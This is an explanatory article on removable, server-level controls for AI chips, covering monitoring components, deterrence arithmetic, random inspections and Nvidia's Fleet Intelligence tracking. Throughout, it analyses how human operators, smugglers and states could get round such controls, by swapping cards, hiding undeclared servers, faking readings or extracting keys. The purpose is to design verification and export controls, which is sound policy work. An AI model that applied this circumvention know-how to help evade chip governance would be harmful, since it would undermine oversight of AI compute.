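# Which adversaries could removable, server-level controls on AI chips deter?

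## What are off-die retrofits, and whom would they face?

Companies train and run large AI systems on accelerators, processors built for the heavy arithmetic this requires. The best known are Nvidia's data-center graphics processors, or GPUs. Accelerators are expensive and countable, and a handful of firms control their supply, so governments have begun to regulate AI partly through them, mainly by restricting exports. Some researchers want to go further and build the rules into the equipment. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for secure components in AI chips, or in the hardware around them, that help verify compliance or restrict use.

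An off-die retrofit is a governance control added to an existing AI server without changing the die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The retrofit changes other parts of the server or its software. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a contrasting approach, in which thousands of small security blocks are spread through the circuits of a new accelerator, so that removing them means attacking the chip itself. To get around an off-die control, an owner may need only a screwdriver. They can unplug the added part, swap it for an ordinary one, or move the accelerator to another server without the control. How much that matters depends on who the owner is and what they stand to lose by bypassing the control.

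### The parts of an AI server

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the layout of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that works as one large machine. Each accelerator module has a die at its center and, next to it, high-bandwidth memory that holds the model and the data in use. Two modules share a circuit board with one ordinary processor (the CPU, which assigns their work) and two network cards. Two of these boards make a tray, the equivalent of a server, and eighteen trays hold the rack's 72 accelerators.

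Four networks connect the trays. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, joins the 72 accelerators through switches in the rack. A back-end network links the racks to one another, a front-end network connects them to storage and the internet, and administrators look after the machines over a separate management network.

Traffic falls quickly with distance from the die, so the places where a retrofit is easiest to fit tend to have the least to observe. For Nvidia's older H100, Petrie and Aarne give roughly 3 terabytes a second between die and memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the standard connection that leads towards the wider network. A device on the PCIe connection could observe at most about a twenty-third as much traffic as passes between die and memory.

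### What each part can observe and stop

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's board that runs independently of the main processor. According to Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, it reads temperature, power draw and fan speed, installs firmware (the low-level code that operates a device) and controls how the server boots. A modified BMC could log all of this and keep a server from starting. Petrie and Aarne think replacing the BMC would be fairly easy, because newer designs put it on a plug-in module and the NVL72 mostly follows that standard. However, they caution that the workload's data do not pass through the module, which makes it easier for an attacker to feed it false readings.

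Network cards are better placed because everything one server sends another over the back-end network goes through them. The more powerful cards, called data processing units (DPUs), have their own processors, which can filter, encrypt and log the traffic. A modified card could record a transfer or drop it. Petrie and Aarne consider this a strong candidate and point to Amazon, which fits its own cards in NVL72 systems and already uses such cards to isolate its customers' virtual machines from one another.

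NVLink lets 72 accelerators exchange results without sending them through a network card, so a control on the card would miss them unless it also read the accelerators' memory directly. Nvidia supports direct reads by other companies' devices, but a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake these reads. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which shields a workload from the machine's operator, blocked such reads entirely.

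A root-of-trust chip holds secret keys and checks the signature on a server's firmware before the server starts, so it can stop unsigned firmware from booting. The server can also use those keys to produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it booted, which a verifier such as a regulator, chip maker or treaty partner can check remotely. Servers have usually had separate chips for security and management, but Byrne's *Axiado Rethinks Server Security, Control* describes one company's design that combines them. The chip doesn't show what the server computes after booting, and it can attest only to the board it sits on. The H100 has a separate root of trust, with keys fused into the GPU at manufacture (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

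Software on the host CPU can observe the workload most directly. An agent there can list the jobs and log the code and data that go into them. Petrie and Aarne cite the firm EQTY Lab, whose system signs such logs with keys held in the CPU and GPU, which makes them hard to forge. But they note that a developer can run different software, without the agent. A developer might also disguise AI training as another kind of workload. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures in cooperative cloud environments, but that nobody has systematically tested them on disguised workloads.

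Power meters sit further from the chip. Falsifying a power reading takes physical work, so Petrie and Aarne value the meter as a cross-check on other data. But Ansari points out that power readings alone do not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and found no published study of how often they raise false alarms. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that a verifier compare the total computation an operator declares with an estimate, based on power draw, of how much the machines did. The estimate is imprecise, so a small amount of undeclared work could fit within the margin of error.

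A network tap copies the traffic on a cable so that a verifier can compare it with the traffic the declared jobs should produce. Baker and colleagues list two difficulties. First, the copies are useless if the traffic is encrypted and nobody shares the key. Second, tapping every link between accelerators would mean redesigning hardware that is proprietary or shares a package with the chip, while taps further out miss much of the communication. Taps and meters don't stop any job from running by themselves.

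The last kind of retrofit is a secure enclosure, a sealed housing around a chip, a tray or a whole rack. It can reveal interference but provides no information about the workload. Tamper-evident enclosures only show traces of opening, while tamper-responsive ones react, for instance by erasing keys or destroying the accelerator.

### Recording, alerting and blocking

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide the field into mechanisms that give outsiders visibility and mechanisms that enforce rules. For questions of deterrence, "visibility" covers too much. Evidence that turns up next year and a warning that arrives tonight weigh differently with someone deciding whether to cheat. It helps to separate three jobs:

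- **Recording:** the control stores evidence that someone may read later.
- **Alerting:** word reaches the verifier while there is still time to act.
- **Blocking:** the forbidden job does not run, or the machine stops.

The same device can record, alert or block, depending on what it is connected to. A power meter can record its readings on a disk, or alert the regulator if it has a line to them. If it is wired to a circuit breaker, it can block a forbidden job, but the breaker will cut off the permitted jobs too.

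A record is useful only if somebody collects it before the owner wipes or fakes it. An alert needs a connection and someone at the other end with the power to act. Since owners can cut connections, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" message, and that someone investigate when one fails to arrive. The drawback is that any broken cable would also look like a violation.

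Some servers lack a constant network connection for legitimate reasons. For these, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes operating licenses that must be renewed periodically. The hardware checks the license locally, and the chip slows down or shuts off once it expires. This blocks unlicensed use without anyone monitoring the server, but it requires control over the accelerator, which an added part does not have by default.

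### Removal and binding

The accelerator's arithmetic does not run through the BMC, the root-of-trust chip, the meter or the tap, so the accelerator can compute as before if the owner removes the added part. A server does need some of these components, since it cannot join a cluster without a network card and may not start without a BMC. But the owner can replace a network card that carries the added controls with an ordinary one.

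To change this, a designer has to bind the accelerator to the control, so that the accelerator is unusable without it. One way is to have the accelerator run firmware that needs regular cryptographic authorisation, which comes only through the control and only while the owner keeps to the rules. Adding this requirement to the firmware would probably take substantial help from the chip's designer, because secure boot lets a device run only firmware its manufacturer has signed. Another way is to place the control on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. A third is to seal the accelerator and control together in an enclosure that wrecks the accelerator if someone cuts the control out.

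*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines the last two. It proposes putting a "guarantee processor", a small computer with an openly published design, between the accelerator and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof housing. The processor could, for example, need a firmware update every three months and block the accelerator if none came.

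The binding between a control and a chip is only as strong as the features it relies on. CNAS warns that commercial hardware mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the machine. If nothing binds the control to the chip, the control depends on someone noticing its removal, such as an inspector checking a list of serial numbers, an administrator who asks about a missing signal, or an employee who reports it.

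### Why anyone wants retrofits

Building the control into the accelerator therefore looks better, and Petrie and Aarne agree that it would be the most secure option. They compare four routes.

*Integrated hardware* is built into the accelerator's die or circuit board. It has the best access to data, but it requires the manufacturer's help and cannot be added to a chip that has already left the factory.

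*Retrofitted hardware* is a separate device in a spare slot, or a replacement for a part such as the network card or the BMC. It depends less on the manufacturer than integrated hardware does, but Petrie and Aarne concede that an attacker may find it easier to decouple from the accelerator. They suggest a retrofitted enclosure as a possible defense. Installing the part after manufacture also adds a step to the supply chain that someone has to guard.

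*Firmware* changes use processors that servers already contain, including some on the accelerator's die. Code that runs on the die is not strictly an off-die retrofit, but it can be installed on existing chips, and an off-die control may be unable to restrict those chips without it.

*Software* is the quickest to deploy. It can produce a credible record of what ran, and cannot prevent the owner from running something else.

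The argument against waiting for integrated hardware is that it would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. The new chips would then have to displace the old ones. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI on installed Nvidia computing power, Petrie and Aarne estimate that an older generation stops being useful for frontier development, the building of the most advanced models, 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer began in October 2026, the old chips would stop being useful for frontier development between mid-2030 and autumn 2034.

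The estimate of 1 to 4 years is a rough guess, since Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. The displacement would take longer if the growth in computing power slowed. Ansari cites another estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for wide deployment. Aarne was an author of both estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

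Petrie and Aarne think that retrofitted parts or firmware could be in place within 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward, and they name ease of integration as their main uncertainty. A slow retrofit could therefore take longer than a fast redesign. But a redesign can't change the accelerators already sold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that a significant share of the world's computing power will stay outside any hardware regime during the changeover. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

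This applies especially to treaties, because states may reach one at short notice and some parties may be barred from buying Nvidia's newest chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes measurements of power, heat and network traffic among its ways of checking how chips at declared sites are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some tamper-proofing could be added to existing chips with temporary physical access, which means someone would have to let the installers in.

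### The adversaries

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break the rules only if they expect to stay undetected, from overt ones, who break them openly. They count AI companies under domestic regulation as covert. Because employees may talk, a company would involve only a few trusted people in a scheme to break the rules, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret effort and thousands to an open one.

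Smugglers need other skills. They can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set one up in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

A cloud company that wants to prove its own compliance is not an adversary in this sense, but some of its customers may be.

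| Adversary | Who holds the hardware | Skills and money | Does it hide? | Who can punish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a compliant cloud | The cloud company; the customer has remote access | Anything from one person to a large firm; attacks through software | Yes | The cloud, by closing the account; regulators and courts |
| Smuggler or reseller | The smuggler, then the buyer | Front companies and freight; little need for chip expertise | Yes, at least until delivery | The exporting state, where its law reaches; suppliers, by refusing further sales |
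| Data-center owner who means to cheat | The owner, at all hours | Good engineers, but few who can share the secret | Yes | The regulator and courts of its own country |
| Rival state under an agreement | The state or its companies | National laboratories; hundreds of specialists | Yes, while it wants the agreement to last | The other parties, through sanctions or by leaving the agreement |
| Host state that seizes a facility | The state, from the day of the seizure | National laboratories; thousands of specialists | No | Foreign governments; suppliers, by withholding parts and updates |

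The rows can overlap. A smuggler may sell to a state laboratory that has tools the smuggler lacked. A data-center owner may cheat with its government's approval, in which case the regulator that should punish the owner is on its side. And a state that has hidden its violations for years can stop hiding them within hours, without replacing or moving its machines.

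## What must a control do to deter someone?

An owner who could easily unscrew a control may still leave it in place, if removing it would cost more than it gains. The comparison fits on one line. Breaking the rule does not pay when

C + pL > G

G is what the adversary gains from the violation, such as the profit on a smuggled server or a few months' lead in training a model. C is the cost of getting round the control. L is the loss that somebody can actually impose on the adversary afterwards. The last term, p, is the chance that the verifier detects the violation early enough for a response to do some good and can show who was behind it. The adversary always bears C but suffers L only sometimes, so L is multiplied by p.

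A control can raise C by making the violation harder, or p by making it more visible. It does not affect L, which depends on courts imposing fines, chip makers cutting off supplies, and governments imposing sanctions. Even a perfect sensor cannot make up for the absence of these penalties.

The formula assumes an adversary who cares only about the average outcome and knows all four numbers. Real adversaries have to guess p, and whether they are deterred depends on that guess. A company's engineers may also fear prison more than the company fears a fine. So the formula predicts behavior poorly, but it shows which number a proposed control would change.

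### One-off costs and costs per server

The adversary's total cost for N servers is C = F + cN, where F is the one-time cost of finding a method that works and c is the cost of applying it to each server.

Suppose a company could gain $100 million by secretly using 1,000 servers in a way its regulator forbids. Developing a workaround for the control costs $2 million and applying it costs $1,000 per server, so C, the total cost of getting round the control, is $3 million. The regulator could impose a loss of $500 million. To deter the company, the expected loss from punishment must exceed the remaining $97 million, so p, the chance of that punishment, must exceed 97/500, or about 19%.

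| Change to the invented case | C | p needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3m | above 19.4% |
| c rises to $50,000 | $52m | above 9.6% |
| c rises to $100,000 | $102m | none: the cost alone deters |
| L falls to $150m | $3m | above 64.7% |
| L falls to $50m | $3m | no p is high enough |

If L is below $97 million, even certain detection will not deter, so better sensors make no difference when L is near zero.

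Raising F helps less when companies can share the method for beating the control. Suppose beating it the first time costs $50 million. For the single company, C rises to $51 million and the necessary p falls to about 10%. But if ten companies of the same size share the method, or buy it from whoever found it, each pays $5 million plus its own $1 million for the servers, and the necessary p returns to about 19%. If a method works on every server, even a large one-off cost becomes small per machine. A claim that a control is "hard to break" is therefore of little use without knowing whether the second break is as hard as the first.

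The penalty also has to grow with the size of the violation. If the gain grows with the number of servers, a company cheating on 10,000 of them stands to make $1 billion. At the original prices C is only $12 million, so a maximum penalty of $500 million no longer deters the company at any p.

The number of servers an adversary must compromise depends on its aim. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing sensitive data might take a single compromised device, whereas escaping a licensing rule might take thousands or millions. F is therefore the main obstacle for a thief, while c matters much more to someone evading a license.

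If nothing binds an off-die part to the accelerator, both costs are low. The adversary has hardly any method to discover, and c is the price of an ordinary replacement part and a technician's time. Binding the part to the accelerator is one way to raise c. Without that binding, nearly all the deterrence has to come from pL. Altering 1,000 servers by hand may raise pL a little, because it takes more people than a software exploit does, and any of them might talk.

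### How often would inspectors find an altered server?

Inspectors cannot open every machine, but they can detect tampering by checking a random sample. If an operator has altered 100 of its 10,000 servers, or 1%, and inspectors pick 300 at random, each pick has about a 99% chance of being unaltered. The chance that all 300 are unaltered is about 0.99^300, or roughly 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server. Fleet size hardly affects this chance, so 300 picks would work about as well among 100,000 servers with 1% altered.

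*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to check satellites for hidden nuclear warheads, uses the same calculation, which it compares to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. It adds that inspections give the other parties some assurance and confront a would-be violator with a risk of discovery. The study calls this the basis of many verification regimes, including that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

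The 95% figure assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered server when they open one. If they do so only half the time, the figure falls to about 78%, and if they do so one time in ten, to about 26%. It also assumes that 100 servers have been altered. If only 10 have, a sample of 300 includes one only about a quarter of the time, and inspectors would have to sample about 2,600 to get back to 95%. Petrie and Aarne expect a careful company to exploit this by tampering with only as many devices as it could plausibly report as lost.

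Innocent damage makes evidence of tampering harder to interpret. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes inspection models that include false alarms as well as missed violations, and AI data centers would produce many false alarms because technicians often open the servers. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days; confirmed hardware problems accounted for 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If ordinary repairs had broken the seals on 1% of an honest operator's servers, a sample of 300 servers would include about three with broken seals. If a dishonest operator had the same repair record and had altered another 1% of its servers, the sample would include about six. A single broken seal would not prove tampering, because the operator could always attribute it to a repair.

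The most serious limitation is that inspectors can sample only the servers they are shown. If the operator keeps the 100 altered machines in another building and leaves them off the list, inspectors have no chance of finding one, however many of the listed servers they open. The IAEA has had the same problem. In *IAEA Safeguards*, a booklet for general readers, the agency said that the inspections planned for Iraq's main research reactor would have been more than adequate to detect any diversion (IAEA, 1983). That may well have been true of the reactor, but in the early 1990s it emerged that the agency had failed to detect nuclear work outside the facilities Iraq had declared. Its member states then concluded that it should verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. A random sample of declared servers tests only whether the operator's declaration is correct.

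Baker and colleagues argue more generally that a rational cheater picks the part of a verification regime where the risk of discovery is lowest, so the regime's chance of catching the cheater is roughly that of its weakest part. They allow exceptions, such as when the weakest part is also the most expensive to exploit. If an inspection has a 95% chance of detecting cheating but the regime has only a 5% chance of noticing an undeclared building, the regime's overall chance of detection is, for most purposes, 5%.

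### When should the inspectors come?

An owner who knows the inspection dates can put the original parts back the day before. Inspection games model this contest between an inspector who can make only a limited number of visits and someone who wants to cheat between them. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher (1962) and Kuhn (1963) introduced these games because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor their arms control agreements.

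von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends Dresher's version, in which the inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods and the other side can count the visits already made. His formula gives a slightly surprising answer in the simplest case. Suppose there are two months, one visit and one intended violation, and discovery costs the violator as much as success would bring. The inspector should come in the first month with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the second. Tossing a fair coin would be worse, because whenever the visit falls in the first month, the owner knows that the second is safe.

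If both sides choose in secret, the owner in this game still cheats some of the time. Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector can do better by committing to the random schedule in advance, so that the owner knows the odds but not the dates. Von Stengel confirms for his more general game that the owner then obeys the law as long as any inspections remain. After the last inspection, nothing deters the owner. For AI servers, this suggests that a regulator should announce how often it inspects on average, draw the dates at random, and never let an operator know that the year's inspections have run out.

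### Detection in time

The nuclear field has long insisted that detection be early. The American planners who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for atomic energy in 1945 and 1946 wanted "early, unambiguous and reliable signals" that a nation was moving towards atomic warfare. The IAEA's model for agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), made early detection a standard. Paragraph 28, as quoted in the 1983 booklet, sets the objective of timely detection when a state diverts significant quantities of nuclear material, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

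To apply the standard, the agency had to set four numbers: how much material is significant, how quickly it must detect a diversion, how likely it must be to detect one, and how often it may raise a false alarm. For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state needs to make one explosive device. According to the booklet, setting such numbers involves policy as well as physics. Anyone writing rules for AI servers would have to choose four equivalent numbers, starting with how many servers must run for how long to count as a significant violation.

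The "in time" condition is hard to meet for AI because a violation produces a file. Ansari notes that anyone who gains access to a trained model can copy and distribute it without the physical constraints that apply to fissile material. A regulator who finds the altered servers after training has finished can confiscate them, but the model may already be elsewhere. Late discovery can still lead to punishment, so it counts towards p where the punishment is enough to deter, but it is much less useful where the verifier needed to stop the model from existing.

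*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, and the leader has to detect the work within that time. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster and leaves the leader less time to detect it. A program started in month 12 catches up in 8.6 months, and one started in month 24 takes 5.7 months.

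Gan's payoffs fit the condition above. In his example, complying is worth 2.5 to a country, cheating undetected is worth 3.2, and cheating and being found out in time is worth 1.0, because the rival then resumes development as well. So G is 0.7, L is 2.2, and p must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

A chance of timely detection as low as 32% is enough to make a calculating government indifferent between cheating and complying. But if the government cheats anyway, through miscalculation or bravado, it succeeds 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either country in the example would agree to. A control can therefore be good enough to deter and still offer poor protection if deterrence fails. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says there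 is no evidence for setting the most important of them, so the 32% figure doesn't show what a real agreement would need.

### Who imposes the loss?

Much writing on chip controls concentrates on detection and gives L too little attention. The IAEA's booklet acknowledges that detection might not be a meaningful risk to a state that expects no effective sanctions. It describes the collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 as not very effective, and notes that states are very reluctant to say in advance how they would punish a breach. It considers the separate reactions of individual governments more promising, once the agency has raised the alarm.

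Punishment often hurts the punisher too. In Gan's model, the only penalty is that the other country resumes the race, which raises the risk of catastrophe for both. The threat deters only if that country would prefer racing to waiting while its rival pulls ahead. In his example it does, by a modest margin. A regulator may also be unwilling to close its own country's leading AI company, and a chip maker may be unwilling to give up a large customer. The L in the condition is the loss the adversary expects given what others would be willing to do, and it may be far below the maximum fine in the statute.

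### Covert and overt adversaries

A covert adversary fears L and will make sacrifices to stay hidden. A tamper-evident seal can be enough to stop such an adversary, even if anyone with a knife could cut it, because a cut seal would reveal the tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient when the purpose is to verify what an owner has been doing, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed.

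Covert adversaries will probably try to lower p. Besides keeping their tampering small, companies might buy knowledge of a firmware flaw that gives them a plausible excuse, or exploit an ambiguity in the wording of the rule. Both tactics make attribution harder, since the verifier may see that something is wrong but be unable to show that anyone intended it. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that helps design the control, as it might insist on doing under a treaty, could also steer the design towards an enclosure with a hidden weakness, for instance to a particular kind of laser.

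An overt adversary already treats p as 1 and accepts L, so better evidence would not deter it. Deterring it requires raising C or shrinking G. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore want a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the control or extract its keys. Each failed attempt then destroys some of the computing power the attacker hoped to gain. They are cautious about how long this would hold against a state's experts, because one flaw in the control's logic might let the state bypass the control on all its accelerators. The state would then incur F only once, and c would be close to zero.

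Good verification may push a government from cheating secretly to cheating openly. According to the IAEA's booklet, the risk of detection should be high enough that a state determined to get nuclear weapons would prefer some route other than secret diversion, such as withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The agency could accept that because an open withdrawal would alarm other governments and might bring severe penalties. Under an AI agreement, the warning could be less useful because the state would already have working servers.

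### How capable must the attacker be?

Ansari sorts adversaries by what they can do to a chip.

*Commercial actors* want to avoid license costs or reporting. He expects them to use mostly logical attacks, such as modifying weakly protected firmware or disguising a workload so that a classifier mislabels it. Signed firmware and hardware roots of trust can in principle counter these attacks.

*Well-resourced non-state actors* in permissive countries can also attack the hardware, though selectively. They can use equipment sold on the open market to infer secret keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or to disturb its voltage as it checks a license.

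*Nation-states* have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for them. He worries more about a backdoor planted during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run.

He concludes from this that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof. It should make circumvention more expensive than compliance for the first two groups. It should also ensure that an attack by a state leaves evidence, which inspectors could find by examining the hardware, cutting sample chips open or spotting discrepancies in a register. He calls this tamper-evident assurance and compares it to the IAEA's approach.

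The argument is sound for a control built into the die, but it applies poorly to a removable part. A commercial operator may be able to get round a control on a network card just by swapping the card, without any of the attacks on Ansari's list. Attacks by states, which Ansari says do not scale, can also scale here, because replacing thousands of cards is routine maintenance, while editing thousands of chips with an ion beam is very laborious. Swapping cards may also leave no evidence. An ion beam leaves marks on the chip, but an accelerator that has spent six months next to an ordinary card looks the same as one that hasn't, even if inspectors cut it open.

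A seal across the joint between the accelerator and the control would make skill matter more, because an attacker would have to forge or repair the seal to hide the removal. Without a seal, the differences that matter between adversaries are their access to the machines, how many people they can trust, and how much they fear being found out. A small company with a key to the server room may be better placed to remove the control than a foreign intelligence service without one.

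Ansari's standard for states also depends on L, which his tiers leave out. Evidence that a state has attacked its own chips deters it only if other states will act on the evidence. He acknowledges that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps, and that the IAEA works by consent and cannot enforce anything on its own authority. A lack of enforcement lowers L. He also acknowledges that chips, unlike nuclear material, emit no radiation that could be detected at a border, so p is lower for chips.

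### Three verdicts

A control *constrains* an adversary if it makes the forbidden use impossible for them, or if they believe that C + pL exceeds G. A control can therefore constrain an adversary even if it can be broken or blocks nothing. For example, a simple power meter constrains a company that is sure its regulator would notice a false reading and shut the company down.

A control *gives evidence only* if the adversary goes ahead and the control accurately reveals this, but too late, or to people who cannot or will not impose a sufficient loss. The evidence may still be valuable, because it can help other states prepare or persuade a court years later. For example, if a state openly removes an inspectorate's seals, other states can prepare even if nobody stops it.

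A control *gives false assurance* if the adversary can break the rule while the control still reports compliance. This is the worst of the three outcomes, and worse than having no control, because the verifier may rely on those reports and cut back on inspections or intelligence gathering.

Whether a removable control deters someone depends largely on what happens when it is removed. If the verifier stops receiving reports and someone has to explain why, the control at least provides evidence of the removal. If the owner can plug the same part into an idle server, where it keeps signing reports that everything is in order, the control gives false assurance. The same part, with flawless cryptography, could produce either result, depending on whether its reports are tied to the accelerator they are supposed to describe.

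## Can a compliant cloud prove what its servers did and police its customers?

A cloud company that obeys the rules will not unplug its own controls, so removability, the main weakness of an off-die retrofit, hardly matters in its case. But outsiders can't easily tell it apart from a company that cheats. A regulator may want evidence before licensing its next shipment of chips, and Nvidia may want evidence before selling to it. Some of the company's customers may also be less honest, and it may have to answer for what they do on its machines.

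### How a record reaches the verifier

Suppose the cloud wants to show that one accelerator spent an hour working for customer 417 at 90% of its capacity. To build this record, a program on the host CPU reads how busy the accelerator was, the BMC reads the power draw, and the DPU counts the data going in and out. The customer number comes from the cloud's scheduling software, because no sensor can measure it.

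The server then computes a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and signs the hash with a private key held in hardware. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later changes a reading from 90% to 20%, the check fails. But the hardware signs whatever record the program submits, so a false reading also gets a valid signature.

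A signature alone doesn't show when the server made it, and the cloud controls the server's clock. The verifier can establish the earliest and latest times the server could have signed a record. If it sends out a fresh random number every hour and requires each record to contain the latest one, the server cannot have signed the record before that number existed. If the record's hash then has to reach the verifier within five minutes, the server cannot have written the record the following week. The verifier needs only the hash at this stage, so the cloud can keep its customers' details private until an audit.

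Each stored record can include the hash of the one before it, forming a chain in which deleting or rewriting a record breaks the link to the next. A cloud could still drop the newest records, or keep two chains and show each auditor the more convenient one, unless the verifier already holds the latest hash.

Finally, someone has to check the records. A cloud with 8,000 accelerators that writes one record per accelerator per hour produces 5.76 million records in a 30-day month. Software can check the signatures and look for gaps, but a person has to decide what to do about records that fail these checks.

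### Authentic records and complete records

All of this establishes authenticity, meaning that nobody has altered the records since the server signed them. Completeness, meaning that no record is missing, is harder to establish because a signature can only authenticate a record that exists.

If a cloud has 1,000 servers and gives a verifier flawless records for only 900, the verifier can't find the other 100 by checking those records. Numbering the records reveals when some are missing from a log that a server has started, but not when a server never started a log.

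To check that a cloud's records are complete, the verifier needs a list of machines from a source other than the cloud, and an account of every hour on each machine. In a 30-day month, 8,000 accelerators have 5.76 million hours available. If customers rented 70% of those hours, about 1.73 million remain, equivalent to 2,400 accelerators running all month. An honest cloud would say that the machines were idle or under repair during those hours. To prove it, the cloud needs signed records of those hours too, preferably with power readings, since a busy accelerator draws several times as much power as an idle one.

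Some records will go missing for innocent reasons, such as a crashed program or a broken connection. A verifier that tolerates a loss of 0.5% accepts 28,800 unexplained accelerator-hours, enough to run 40 accelerators all month. That may be harmless when the rule concerns training runs on thousands of accelerators, but less so for smaller violations.

The outside list of machines could come from the manufacturer's sales records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company had studied all of Megaspeed International's deployments of Nvidia GPUs and "counted every one". American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, over suspected diversion, and the company denies wrongdoing. Such a count can show that no machine is missing on the day, but not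 what the machines did between counts or for whom.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers data centers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this work. It introduced the service in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Nvidia (2026) presents it mainly as a way to run a large fleet well by finding overheated machines, failing parts and idle GPUs. The service is meant for customers who manage their own infrastructure, and early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

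The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, which displays the customer's whole fleet on one dashboard. The readings include power, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth and hardware errors. The service also checks whether servers have consistent drivers and firmware. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that others can audit it.

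The agent only reads data and does not change how the GPU works, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation only for the last two. The service can therefore report readings from an H100, which is a Hopper chip, but cannot cryptographically confirm that they come from a genuine, correctly configured chip. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the chip, since the H100 has its own keys.

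Even on the newer chips, the attestation confirms only that the components are authentic and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. It does not include the customer's name or a description of the job, which a regulator might hope to have.

Fleet Intelligence can keep records and alert anyone who is watching, but it cannot block anything. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia left out any way to disable a GPU because it wanted to head off fears of a remote kill switch. Jacobs also thought the original, voluntary version was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to take part.

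### The requirement of November 2026

Nvidia has since made the tool less voluntary. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia would have to enroll to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Enrollment was still voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. It had not clarified whether existing partners would have to enroll too.

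On 30 November Nvidia went further, saying it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI accelerators. The requirement is meant to let them show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement more narrowly, as covering "some" overseas providers. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

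The announcement left out much of what would determine its effect. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia made the announcement the day before a series of congressional hearings on how its chips had reached China. Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's head of legal affairs, were due to answer questions from the House in private on 1 and 2 December, and Huang was due to appear publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

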